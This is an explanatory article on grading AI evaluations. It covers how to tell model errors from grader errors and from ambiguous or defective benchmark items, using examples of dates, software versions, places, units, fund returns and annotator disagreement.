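# Telling model errors from ambiguous questions when grading AI evaluations

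## What a grade assumes about the question

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a rule to the output to decide whether the system succeeded. Companies publish evaluation scores when they release a model. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the scores also inform the company's decisions about deployment and safety. Each score adds up the grades on individual questions. If a question leaves open a date, a place or the meaning of a word, a response can differ from the expected answer and still be correct, but it is then wrongly marked as a mistake. People also sometimes blame the question when the model was wrong.

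### From question to score

An item is one question or task together with whatever is used to grade it. Most items include an answer key, which contains one or more reference answers. The model responds to the question, a grader compares the response with the key and gives a verdict, and the score is the share of favourable verdicts. Researchers often average over several attempts because a model's answers vary from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, language models and people. Human graders are the standard for judging the other two, but they are slow and expensive.

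The simplest grader in code is exact match, which accepts a response only if it is identical to the reference answer. It takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it rejects correct paraphrases. On a set of 115 correct and 26 wrong answers, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones. Containment, a looser rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

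Programming tasks usually use a set of tests instead of a written answer key. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model is given the problem description and the code but never the tests, and passes only if its change satisfies all of them.

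An LLM judge is a language model that reads a question, its answer key and another model's response, then grades the response. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose judge grades each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The judge's instructions are lenient about form. For example, a number only has to be right to the last significant figure of the key, so if the key is 120k, 115k is correct and 113k is incorrect.

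All these graders normally rely on each item having exactly one right answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls that answer the "gold label" and gives an example of an item with more than one right answer. Asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory, an American may think of fans of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch reader may know the word as a wartime slur and answer yes. If the answer key has only one of these answers, the grader will mark the other wrong.

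Some written grading instructions assume that each question has one right answer. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of SimpleQA, the judge must count a response that offers several candidates without committing to one as not attempted. This rule is sensible when a question has one right answer, since a model could otherwise list guesses until one was correct, but it denies credit to a model that gives both answers to a question with two. Anthropic proposes checking the assumption by asking whether two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict on a response.

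### Ambiguous, underspecified and vague questions

Philosophers of language call a sign ambiguous when it has several legitimate interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the word "bat" as an example. "How much does a bat weigh?" has one answer for the animal and another for the sports equipment. Each legitimate interpretation of an item is a reading, and the reading determines what counts as a right answer. The word "legitimate" matters because a sign can, in principle, bear almost any interpretation. The surrounding words can also rule out a reading that a word has on its own. In "I want to see you duck", for example, nobody can take "duck" for the bird. For coding tasks, the reviewers in OpenAI's audit likewise tried to separate reasonable ambiguity, which a programmer can often resolve by looking at nearby code, from requirements that nobody could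 have inferred.

A question is underspecified when its words are clear but a necessary detail is missing. The encyclopedia's author has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto, and "I am going to visit one of my sisters" leaves open which one, although no word in it has a double meaning. "What's the capital?", without a country, is a question of this kind. It comes from the examples collected by Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*

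Research on language models does not use the terms "ambiguous" and "underspecified" consistently. Huang and colleagues also count double meanings as underspecification, such as "the Giants", which may be a football or a baseball team. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, separates requests with several complete answers, which it calls ambiguous, from requests that an agent cannot fulfil until it obtains missing information. The broad sense of "ambiguous" is the most useful for grading. In this sense, an input is ambiguous when its wording or missing context allows two or more readings with different right answers. Underspecification is then the kind of ambiguity that comes from missing context.

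Vagueness differs from ambiguity. A term is vague when it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A speaker can choose which meaning of an ambiguous word to use. "Child", for example, can mean offspring of any age or only young offspring. But the speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because ordinary usage has no such cut-off.

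A question's author can fix an ambiguous question by adding the missing words, but to fix a vague one, they have to invent a threshold. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that a detailed rubric (written criteria for the judge) deals with ambiguity but does not always remove vagueness.

Difficulty does not make a question ambiguous. A very distant digit of pi has one correct value even if nobody has computed it, and the same is true of most disputed facts. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness distinguishes a clear question that people lack the means to answer from incompleteness "in the question itself", and only the incompleteness is a fault in the wording.

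Automatic tools can mistake doubt about the facts for ambiguity in the question. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to flag underspecified questions. One question it flagged asked who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The model's stated reason was that historians dispute what killed Franz Liszt's father, but the question still has only one reading. The answer key assumes he died of typhoid, so the key is wrong if he didn't. If he did, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong to name Edward Jenner, whose vaccine was against smallpox.

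### An example with two right answers

The question "What date is 60 days after 05/01/2026?" can be read in two ways. In much of the world the day comes first, so the starting date is 5 January and the answer is 6 March. Americans put the month first, as NASA notes in a guide to date notation, so for them the starting date is 1 May and the answer is 30 June. Nothing in the question shows which order is meant. The year-month-day format that the web standards body W3C recommends in *Use international date format (ISO)* would have avoided the problem, since 2026-01-05 has only one established reading.

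Suppose the author is American and the answer key contains only "30 June". Four models respond, and an exact-match program grades them.

| Response | Right if the starting date is | Exact-match verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 5 January | wrong |
| 30 June | 1 May | right |
| 30 June, taking the date as 1 May | 1 May | wrong |
| 5 July | neither | wrong |

Three responses fail, but only 5 July is an arithmetic error. That date is 65 days after 1 May and 181 days after 5 January. The model that answered 6 March calculated correctly and would have passed if the question's author had been British. The response that stated its assumption agrees with the key but fails because of its extra words, which an LLM judge would probably have accepted.

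The bare answer "30 June" passes, but it is a silent reading, meaning that it is correct under one reading of the question and doesn't state which reading the model took. The verdict doesn't show whether the model noticed the other reading. A user who meant 5 January would get a date almost four months too late.

A small piece of notation makes the comparison exact. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, collect all the right answers that an input admits into a set. Written W(x) for an input x, the set here is

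W(x) = {6 March, 30 June}.

An input is ambiguous when W(x) has more than one member. "30 June" and "June 30th" count as one member because they mean the same thing. Different readings of a question also add only one member if they lead to the same answer. "Does the date 60 days after 05/01/2026 fall in 2026?" has two readings, but the answer is yes under both, so W(x) has one member and the unclear date format doesn't affect the grade. Tang and colleagues distinguish W(x), which depends only on the question and the world, from the part of it covered by a particular model's knowledge.

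A grader with this set can test whether the response belongs to W(x), whereas an ordinary grader tests whether it equals the key. Guerdan and colleagues likewise define true performance as the probability that a response falls within the set of valid responses. In a simulation with artificial data, they found that grading against a single label gave scores below true performance, and that the gap widened as the share of items with several right answers grew. If the label is itself a valid answer, every response that matches it is also in the set, so accepting the other valid answers can raise the score but not lower it.

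Vague questions fit the notation less well. If the question is whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall, no fact determines whether "yes" belongs in W(x). Guerdan and colleagues allow several correct responses here too, but someone must still decide how close to the borderline a case has to be to qualify.

### Three causes of a failed item

A response may be marked wrong because of the model, the grader or the item itself. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) give definitions that they applied in an expert audit of six physics benchmarks (published sets of items for comparing models).

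- **Model error:** the question is well posed and the key is correct, but the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question, the key and the answer are all sound, but the grader rejects the answer. In one of their cases, a program gave zero credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equal expression (√6/18)P.
- **Benchmark error:** the question or its key is defective. The defect may be an incorrect key, contradictory conditions, ambiguity, or a missing assumption that the reader needs and cannot infer.

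*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) includes a clear example of an incorrect key. A school-level problem begins with 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the key is 2.

Rejected answers can look alike until someone examines the items. Some of the 48 correct answers that exact match rejected were paraphrases, which is a fault in the grader. Others were rejected because the reference answer was partly wrong, and a better grader would not have fixed that.

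The auditors in the physics study checked the question and the key first, and assessed the response only if both were sound. This order makes sense because graders can't use a defective key to show that an answer is wrong. But the auditors gave each case only one label. They would count the rejected 5 July as a benchmark error, because the date in the question is ambiguous, and the faulty arithmetic would go unrecorded. Graders can detect that error by comparing the response with every member of W(x), since 5 July is in neither the key nor W(x). By contrast, 6 March is a right answer that the key left out.

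Blaming a model for errors caused by the test can make it look much weaker than it is. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents. A researcher then found ambiguous task descriptions, tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After these problems were fixed, the model scored 95%. It also ran in a less restrictive software environment the second time, so the fixes do not account for the whole gain.

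Attributing failures to the benchmark too readily hides real model errors. When models reach about 95% on a test, researchers tend to attribute the remaining failures to "label noise" (faulty or ambiguous items) and move on to a harder test. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked parts of fifteen such benchmarks. Noise explained more than half of the failures on most of them, but models also made genuine mistakes on very simple questions. One question described a person who stirred coffee with a pen, a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked what got full of ink. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 got it wrong.

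A flawed item can also reward a model for guessing what the item's author had in mind. One SWE-bench Verified task has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. The tests for another task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2, while solving that task, recalled the parameter from the software's release history. Such a pass reflects memory of the project as well as programming skill.

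Following the instructions can lower a score. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents were told to reach a stated threshold but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that stopped at the threshold scored worse than models that ignored it.

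## How dates, versions, places and units give one question several right answers

A question can leave many details open besides the order of day and month. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) sorted such gaps into six types. Their questions came from AmbigQA, a dataset that lists the different readings of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Type | Example | Detail that would settle it |
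|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Who was the president? | the year |
| Identity | Who is Ben Stone? | which of several characters with that name |
| Version | Who played Annie? | the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version |
| Scope | Where did fighting happen in WWI? | continent, front or single battle |
| Semantic | What is the flower of the dead in Spanish? | literal translation or cultural symbol |
| Locale | When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018? | the country of broadcast |

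The types overlap, so Su and Cardie let one question belong to several. "Who was the president?", for example, needs both a country and a year. A seventh class, "other", covers unfinished questions and words such as "it" that refer to nothing in the question. The list has no type for units of measurement or for which quantity the asker wants. Its definition of locale mentions local conventions, so that type could include the order of day and month.

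Su and Cardie compared ten language models' explanations of why questions were ambiguous with people's explanations. Almost all the models cited shared names more often than people did, and scope much less often. A model that searches a benchmark for ambiguous items may therefore miss questions whose scope is unclear, such as those that don't specify how detailed the answer should be.

### Dates and the time of asking

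An answer key can allow for both orders of day and month. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) accepts both 18 November and 17 December 1997 as answers to "What date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025?" Many numeric dates have only one reading. 23/4/2025 must be 23 April because there is no 23rd month, and 4/4/2025 is the same day in either order. The order matters only if the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 dates a year.

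A benchmark can also use one date order throughout. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) writes English numeric dates with the day first, so 3 July 2023 becomes 03/07/2023. This makes the answer key consistent, but an American will still read that date as 7 March unless the prompt states the order.

Dates written in words can be just as unclear. *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language* (2025) notes that "this spring" may begin on 1 March or at the equinox on 20 March. In its test of Llama 3.1 405B, 2% of answers failed even though they were as reasonable as the answer key, while 3% failed because of clear misinterpretations or miscalculations.

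Even a complete date can refer to different days, depending on the calendar. *DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024) asks which of four famous people died on 23 April 1616 and accepts either Cervantes or Shakespeare. Spain had adopted the Gregorian calendar by then but England had not, so the two deaths were about ten days apart.

A question with no date in it can depend on when someone asks it. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, made this precise by treating the answer as a function of the question and its context. A context has a type, which is time or place, and a value, such as 2014 or Nigeria. If f(q, c) is the answer to question q in context c, then q depends on context when two values c and c′ exist for which

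f(q, c) ≠ f(q, c′).

The answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. If nothing shows which year the asker means, both names belong in W(x), the set of right answers. Adding "as of 2014" to the question fixes the value of c and leaves Ray Allen as the only right answer.

Before SituatedQA, annotators usually didn't see time-dependent questions as ambiguous and gave the current answer. They often rejected place-dependent questions because they couldn't agree on which place to assume. Place-dependent questions were therefore scarce in existing datasets, and Zhang and Choi had to make their own by deleting place names from questions that contained them.

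If the key doesn't record when its answers were current, correct responses start to fail as the facts change. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks against answers found online in July 2025. The share with outdated keys ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. These figures are approximate, because human reviewers judged about 90% of the retrieved answers accurate. One key, from 2023, still gives China as the most populated country, although India has overtaken it. A model that answers "India" is right if the question is about the present and wrong if it is about the year the key was written.

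Financial answers can change within a day and then change back. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for financial search agents, dates each answer key. Its researchers recorded the correct answers to 109 questions on 14 September 2026 and graded them again on the next two days. Four were wrong on 15 September and right again on 16 September.

### Versions of shows, laws and software

The answer to "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" is 19 April 1987 for the animated shorts and 17 December 1989 for the prime-time show. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a well-formed question that only someone with background knowledge would recognise as ambiguous.

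Laws also have versions. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga et al., 2026), a study of questions about Indian mutual funds, calculates the tax an investor owes after selling shares in a fund. The tax is Rs. 26,145 under the rule in force since July 2024 and Rs. 23,516 under the rule it replaced. The sale takes place in 2026, so the lower figure is wrong. If the question had not given the date of the sale, either rule could have applied.

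Most programs use libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions. A new release of a library can rename a function or change the inputs it accepts, so the same line of code may work in one version and fail in another. A programming task that names the library but not the version can therefore have several correct solutions, each for a different version.

Each of the 328 Python problems in *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) states a library version, and the tests run with that version installed, so it is clear which version the code must work with. One problem asks for a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with an input called `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Because the prompt gave the version, the failure is a model error. Even with the version stated, the strongest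 models in the study solved only about half of the problems on their first attempt.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stating the library version in the prompt. The benchmark covers 29 versions of the libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and separates functions that stayed the same in every version from those that changed. In one task, the model fills in a missing function call. The first prompt contains only the surrounding code, the second adds a description of the function, and the third adds a comment stating the library version. The paper calls an answer "anachronistic" if it is correct only for a different version. Such an answer is a model error under the third prompt, but under the first two it may reflect a legitimate reading of the question, unless the code reveals the version.

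Adding the version did not measurably improve accuracy, but adding the description raised it by 10 to 20 points. The models, up to GPT-5.5, answered in one step without tools. Most often they erred by choosing a real function from the right library that did something else, so the missing version was not the main reason they failed. A benchmark still has to state the version, because otherwise a grader cannot tell an outdated answer from a correct one.

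### Places, names and levels of detail

The right answer can depend on where the asker lives. Zhang and Choi give the example "When was the last time states were created?" The answer is 1 October 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States. Other answers depend on the asker's legal status. For "How much will I get if I sell?", Yadav and colleagues calculate that a non-resident Indian selling one holding would receive Rs. 536,350 after the tax the fund must withhold. A resident would receive Rs. 552,835 and pay any tax later.

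Shared names are easier to deal with because a word or two usually identifies the right person or place. Adding "the country" or "the US state" to "What is the capital of Georgia?" leaves one right answer. The answer to "What does Billy Preston play?" is piano if the question is about the musician and basketball if it is about the athlete.

Researchers disagree about whether a question is ambiguous when it leaves the level of detail open. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered correctly with Rome, Italy or Europe. Lee and colleagues call this question unambiguous because they count two answers as separate readings only if giving both in one response would make one of them false, irrelevant or misleading. By that test, Tbilisi and Atlanta reflect separate readings of a question about the capital of Georgia, since only one is right for each Georgia. Huang and colleagues treat an open level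 of detail as a form of underspecification. Under either definition, someone has to decide whether "Italy" is precise enough to be marked correct.

### Units, scale and measure

If a question doesn't say which unit to answer in, the choice doesn't matter as long as the response states it, since 100 °C and 212 °F are the same temperature. But an ambiguous unit in the question itself can change the result. For example, the correct answer to "How many litres are in 5 gallons?" is 18.9 for US gallons and 22.7 for imperial gallons.

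Punctuation can change a number's scale. The examples in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) show that English uses a comma to group thousands and a point for decimals, while German does the reverse. An English reader would therefore read 123.456 as a little over 123, while a German reader would read it as more than 123,000.

A question can be ambiguous about which quantity to measure even when the unit is clear. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026) cites "How big can this plant become?", which could be about height or diameter. The data a model uses can be ambiguous in the same way. In the records Yadav and colleagues gave to models, a field called "growth" could mean the net amount investors had paid into a group of funds or the change in those funds' total value. For one group, the net payments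 were Rs. 29,329 crore (a crore is 10 million) and the change in value was Rs. 84,955 crore, almost three times as much.

### One fund with five returns

"What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" sounds like a request for a single number. Yadav and colleagues calculated five defensible answers from the fund's published prices up to 30 September 2026. Four details are open:

- **Plan:** investors buy the Direct plan without a distributor. The Regular plan holds the same investments, but its fees include the distributor's commission.
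- **Option:** the growth option keeps all gains in the fund, while the payout option pays some money out along the way.
- **Period:** the return may cover three years or five.
- **Way of investing:** the investor may have paid in one lump sum or a fixed amount every month.

Each row in the table below changes one detail from the row above. All returns are per year, after the fund's expenses but before tax and any exit fee.

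| Plan and option | Way of investing | Period | Return | Detail changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, payout | lump sum | 3 years | 15.12% | |
| Regular, growth | lump sum | 3 years | 13.97% | option |
| Direct, growth | lump sum | 3 years | 14.72% | plan |
| Direct, growth | lump sum | 5 years | 15.67% | period |
| Direct, growth | Rs. 5,000 a month | 5 years | 13.66% | way of investing |

The way of investing makes the largest difference, about two percentage points. The plan makes the smallest, 0.75 points, but that is still about Rs. 29,300 on Rs. 1 million over three years.

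The payout figure shows that "return" itself needs a definition. It accounts for when the investor received each payment, so money paid out early raises the yearly rate. The payout option had the higher return, but for every Rs. 100 invested, it left the investor with Rs. 144.1 in payments and remaining value, less than the Rs. 147.9 from the growth option.

Not every open detail should affect a grade. Yadav and colleagues call a detail material if changing it moves the answer by more than the grading tolerance, and they score only material details. If two readings give the answers a and b, and the tolerance is t, the detail that separates them is material when

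|a − b| > t.

For fund returns, the tolerance t is 5% of the reference answer, with a minimum of 0.5 points. If the reference answer is the Direct plan's 14.72%, t is about 0.74 points. The Regular plan's return differs by 0.75 points, which just exceeds t, so the choice of plan is material. With a tolerance of 6%, it would not be. The result therefore depends on the tolerance, which the evaluator should set according to how precise an answer the user needs.

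The tolerance can also let a grader accept an answer to a different reading of the question. With 14.72% as the key, a grader that only compares numbers would accept 15.12%, the return of another plan and option. Because the two plans' figures were so close, Yadav and colleagues used the label stated in a response, instead of its number, to judge which plan it meant.

Their full list has fourteen such details, including unit and scale, legal jurisdiction and the version of the tax rule. They compiled it from regulations and professional practice, so it shows which details a financial question can omit, but not how often real users omit them.

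### How common ambiguous questions are

Some of the highest estimates of ambiguity come from benchmarks that show a model a picture and ask for a fact about its subject. Ma and colleagues audited two of them and found that 59% of the questions in E-VQA and 47% in InfoSeek were ambiguous. They counted a question as ambiguous if it didn't narrow the answer to the one in the key, given the encyclopedia articles supplied with the benchmark. For example, "When is the mating period of this bird?" could be answered with spring, March to April, or the age at which the bird first mates.

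| Missing detail | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Place or its level of detail | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Attribute, such as height or diameter | 21.5% | 17.3% |
| Time | 10% | 2% |

The InfoSeek figures add up to slightly more than the 47% total. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to how the benchmarks' creators produced the questions, by filling in templates or automatically converting database entries. Both methods tend to drop qualifying words.

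A large share of ambiguous questions may distort a benchmark's scores only slightly. After the researchers repaired E-VQA, mostly by rewording its questions, none of the seven systems' scores changed by more than 1.2 points. Many failures probably had another cause, since the first search step ranked the right article first for only 13% of the questions. After InfoSeek was repaired, three systems gained more than six points, and two of them overtook rivals. But that repair also corrected or removed many unsupported answers, so the reworded questions explain only part of the change.

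Estimates of ambiguity can differ widely even when the questions come from the same source. In SituatedQA, Zhang and Choi found that about 16.5% of the questions in a version of Natural Questions depended on time or place. Su and Cardie report that AmbigQA, which also drew on Natural Questions, found more than half of its questions ambiguous. AmbigQA covered more types of ambiguity and aimed to find every possible answer to each question. SituatedQA counted a question only if at least two annotators voted "yes", rather than "maybe" or "no", on whether its answer depended on context.

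Someone who searches for alternatives finds readings that the wording doesn't suggest. The question about The Simpsons looks clear until the reader learns about the shorts. Similarly, Zhang and Choi point out that an annotator has to know Kazakhstan's history to tell whether the answer to a question about its capital has changed. Searching therefore gives higher estimates of ambiguity than judging the wording, but it can also turn up readings that nobody would have in mind.

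Researchers also make different assumptions about missing dates. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025), a study of questions about data tables, accepts a question without a date if the reader can assume it means the most recent data. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) instructs a model to mark such a question as ambiguous if the answer has changed in roughly the past 20 years. One of its examples is "Who is the administrator of the SBA?" (the US Small Business Administration), which has only one answer if the reader assumes that "is" means now.

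A stricter definition of ambiguity lowers the count. Lee and colleagues reviewed 1,679 questions from AmbigQA's dataset, counting a question as ambiguous only if its answers conflicted with each other. They reclassified 206 ambiguous questions as unambiguous and 15 unambiguous ones as ambiguous, which reduced the number of ambiguous questions from 605 to 414. They had already removed 321 questions whose answers change over time, the kind SituatedQA was built to study.

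### Which readings are legitimate

Graders should count a reading of a question only if a competent asker, someone who knows enough about the subject to ask a sensible question, could have meant it. "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" could literally be about the tax returns that the fund filed, but a competent asker wouldn't mean that. If graders accepted every reading the grammar allows, they could excuse almost any wrong answer. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* comes close to this test in its instructions, which define a phrase as ambiguous if its common interpretations would lead knowledgeable people to different factual answers.

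The test can exclude a number even if it comes from real data. The price of a unit in the payout option falls whenever the fund makes a payment. Someone who treats that price as the growth option's price gets a return of 3.62%, because the calculation leaves out the payments. Yadav and colleagues reject this figure as a misreading. No investor in the fund earned 3.62%, so a competent asker would not want it as the fund's return.

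To check whether a reading is legitimate, graders can write the missing detail into the question and see whether anyone would plausibly ask it. For example, "What did the Direct plan return over three years?" is a normal question, but "What did the payout option return if we ignore the payouts?" is not. Graders should list the legitimate readings before looking at the responses, because it is easy to invent a reading that makes a particular answer right.

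An uncommon reading can still be legitimate. More people may know Billy Preston the musician, but a basketball fan could easily mean the athlete. Even careful annotators can disagree, as Zhang and Choi's did over "when were electric trains introduced", which could refer to the first electric train anywhere or the first in a particular country. A competent person could mean either, so both readings are legitimate. A question writer who wants only the worldwide date can add "anywhere in the world".

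## What disagreement among annotators shows

Many answer keys start with labels from annotators, who follow written instructions. When annotators disagree about an item, it may have two legitimate readings, or someone may have made a mistake. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) distinguishes careless labels, unclear instructions and legitimate disagreement about what a text means. Its example of legitimate disagreement is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say it doesn't, but some regulators have argued that it does.

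Label variation occurs when annotators give the same item different labels, each for a valid reason. An annotation error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misread instruction. The difference matters when a model's answer matches a minority label. If that label reflects a second valid reading of the question, the answer key is incomplete, but if it is an annotation error, the model has made the same mistake as the annotator.

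Most research on this problem uses natural language inference (NLI). Annotators read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

### One true label plus noise

The traditional approach assumes that each item has one true label and that disagreement is noise. Majority vote is the simplest way to remove the noise, but it weights all annotators equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that also estimates how reliable each annotator is. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe later versions that add a difficulty level for each item.

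In the Dawid-Skene model, p(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, and πᵢ(k, l) is the probability that annotator i answers l when the truth is k. If n annotators give an item the labels l₁ to lₙ, then

P(truth is k | l₁, …, lₙ) ∝ p(k) × π₁(k, l₁) × π₂(k, l₂) × … × πₙ(k, lₙ).

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1 over all possible labels. Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates in advance, so the method starts with a guess at the labels, often the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's error rates from that guess, uses them to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

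Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally common as correct answers. The reliable annotator answers yes and the others answer no. Multiplying the probabilities of these three answers gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the correct answer is yes and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is no. The probability of yes is therefore 80%, although a majority vote would choose no.

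The formula assumes that exactly one label is true and that, given this label, annotators err independently of each other. Both assumptions fail on an ambiguous item, where people who share a reading give the same answer for the same reason. If 100 annotators split 60 to 40, and the formula treats each as right 70% of the time, the odds in favour of the majority label are (0.7/0.3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one, even though 40 people chose the other label.

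This can also affect other items. If Americans outnumber Dutch readers among the people labelling "William is such a Cheesehead!", the model counts the Dutch readers' answers as errors and then gives those readers less weight on questions that have only one right answer.

### Studies that collected many labels

If disagreement were only noise, more labels should reveal a single answer. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this with 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets. For each pair, 50 people used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was to be true. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

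For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest: a single bell curve centred on the supposed true answer, and a model that could combine several bell curves. A difficult item might make the single curve wider, but difficulty alone would not add a second peak. For most pairs, both models predicted the ten remaining ratings about equally well. Where they differed, the combined curves nearly always did better, so the extra peaks were not an accident of the ratings used for fitting. Bowman and Dahl summarise the result by saying that 20% of the items are significantly ambiguous.

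A year later, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. It uses items from two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. It therefore can't show how common disagreement is overall, but it shows what happens to a three-of-five majority when many more people label the item.

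Some of the splits nearly disappeared. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who has known "what nothing is" since moving somewhere. Of the 100 annotators, 80 agreed that the speaker had discovered what nothing was after the move. Other items stayed divided. When annotators read that tourist information offices "can be very helpful", 25 thought it followed that some are very unhelpful, 26 saw a contradiction, and 49 chose neutral.

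Choi also tested whether logical words such as "not", "most" and "only" explain which of these items people disagree about. The words accounted for only 3% to 5% of the variation, so a benchmark's author can't find the contested items just by searching for such words.

### What five labels can and cannot show

A short calculation shows why a panel of five often can't tell a slip from a second reading. Suppose an item has two possible labels and each annotator independently chooses the less common one with probability p. The probability that exactly two of the five choose it is

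10 × p² × (1 − p)³.

The chance that exactly two of five annotators choose a label is about 7% if the label is a slip that people make one time in ten, and about 35% if opinion is truly split 60 to 40 against it. Such a three-to-two vote is therefore almost five times as likely when opinion is divided, but slips can still cause most of these votes if divided items are rare. Suppose that among 1,000 items, 100 are divided 60 to 40 and 900 have one right answer and a 10% slip rate. About 35 of the divided items and 66 of the others will have such a vote, so slips cause roughly two thirds of them.

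Small panels also miss real divisions. When opinion is split 60 to 40, five annotators agree unanimously about 9% of the time. About 32% of the time, the less common label wins the vote and becomes the official answer. The same arithmetic applies to raters who must choose between two verdicts on a model's output.

With 100 labels on a question, annotators who slip one time in ten produce about 10 minority labels and a 60–40 split produces about 40, so chance will rarely make the two look alike. But researchers also need the annotators' reasons, because different causes can produce the same counts. A trick question that misleads 40% of people can produce the same split as a question with two legitimate readings, and a valid reading that only one person in ten thinks of can be mistaken for a common slip.

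### Asking for reasons and checking them later

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators to give reasons for their labels and later to reconsider those reasons. The annotators were one of the researchers and three Master's students in computational linguistics. The dataset, VariErr, covers 500 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI.

1. Each annotator gave an item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation.
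2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item without the authors' names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, including their own. Four judgments on each pair made 7,732.
3. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of its explanations still made sense to the person who had written it. A single explanation that its author still accepted was enough to keep the label.

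In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." The annotators used all three labels.

| Label | Explanation in brief | Author's later verdict | Other annotators who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | It is 5 dollars for a piece | rejected | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise mentions only how low the price may be | accepted | 3 of 3 |
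| Neutral | The premise gives no maximum price | accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | The price is 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | rejected | 2 of 3 |

Only the neutral label remains, and it is correct, because a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. The annotator who chose contradiction had treated the minimum as the only price and later withdrew the label. Two other annotators still accepted the explanation for it, so the answer key would have included a wrong answer if it had relied on their judgment.

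In other cases, an annotator gives a real second reading in an explanation. One premise includes the words "Tommy brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators took the head to be Tommy's and chose entailment. One of them also chose neutral because "his" could refer to another man. That annotator stood by the neutral label, and two of the other three accepted it.

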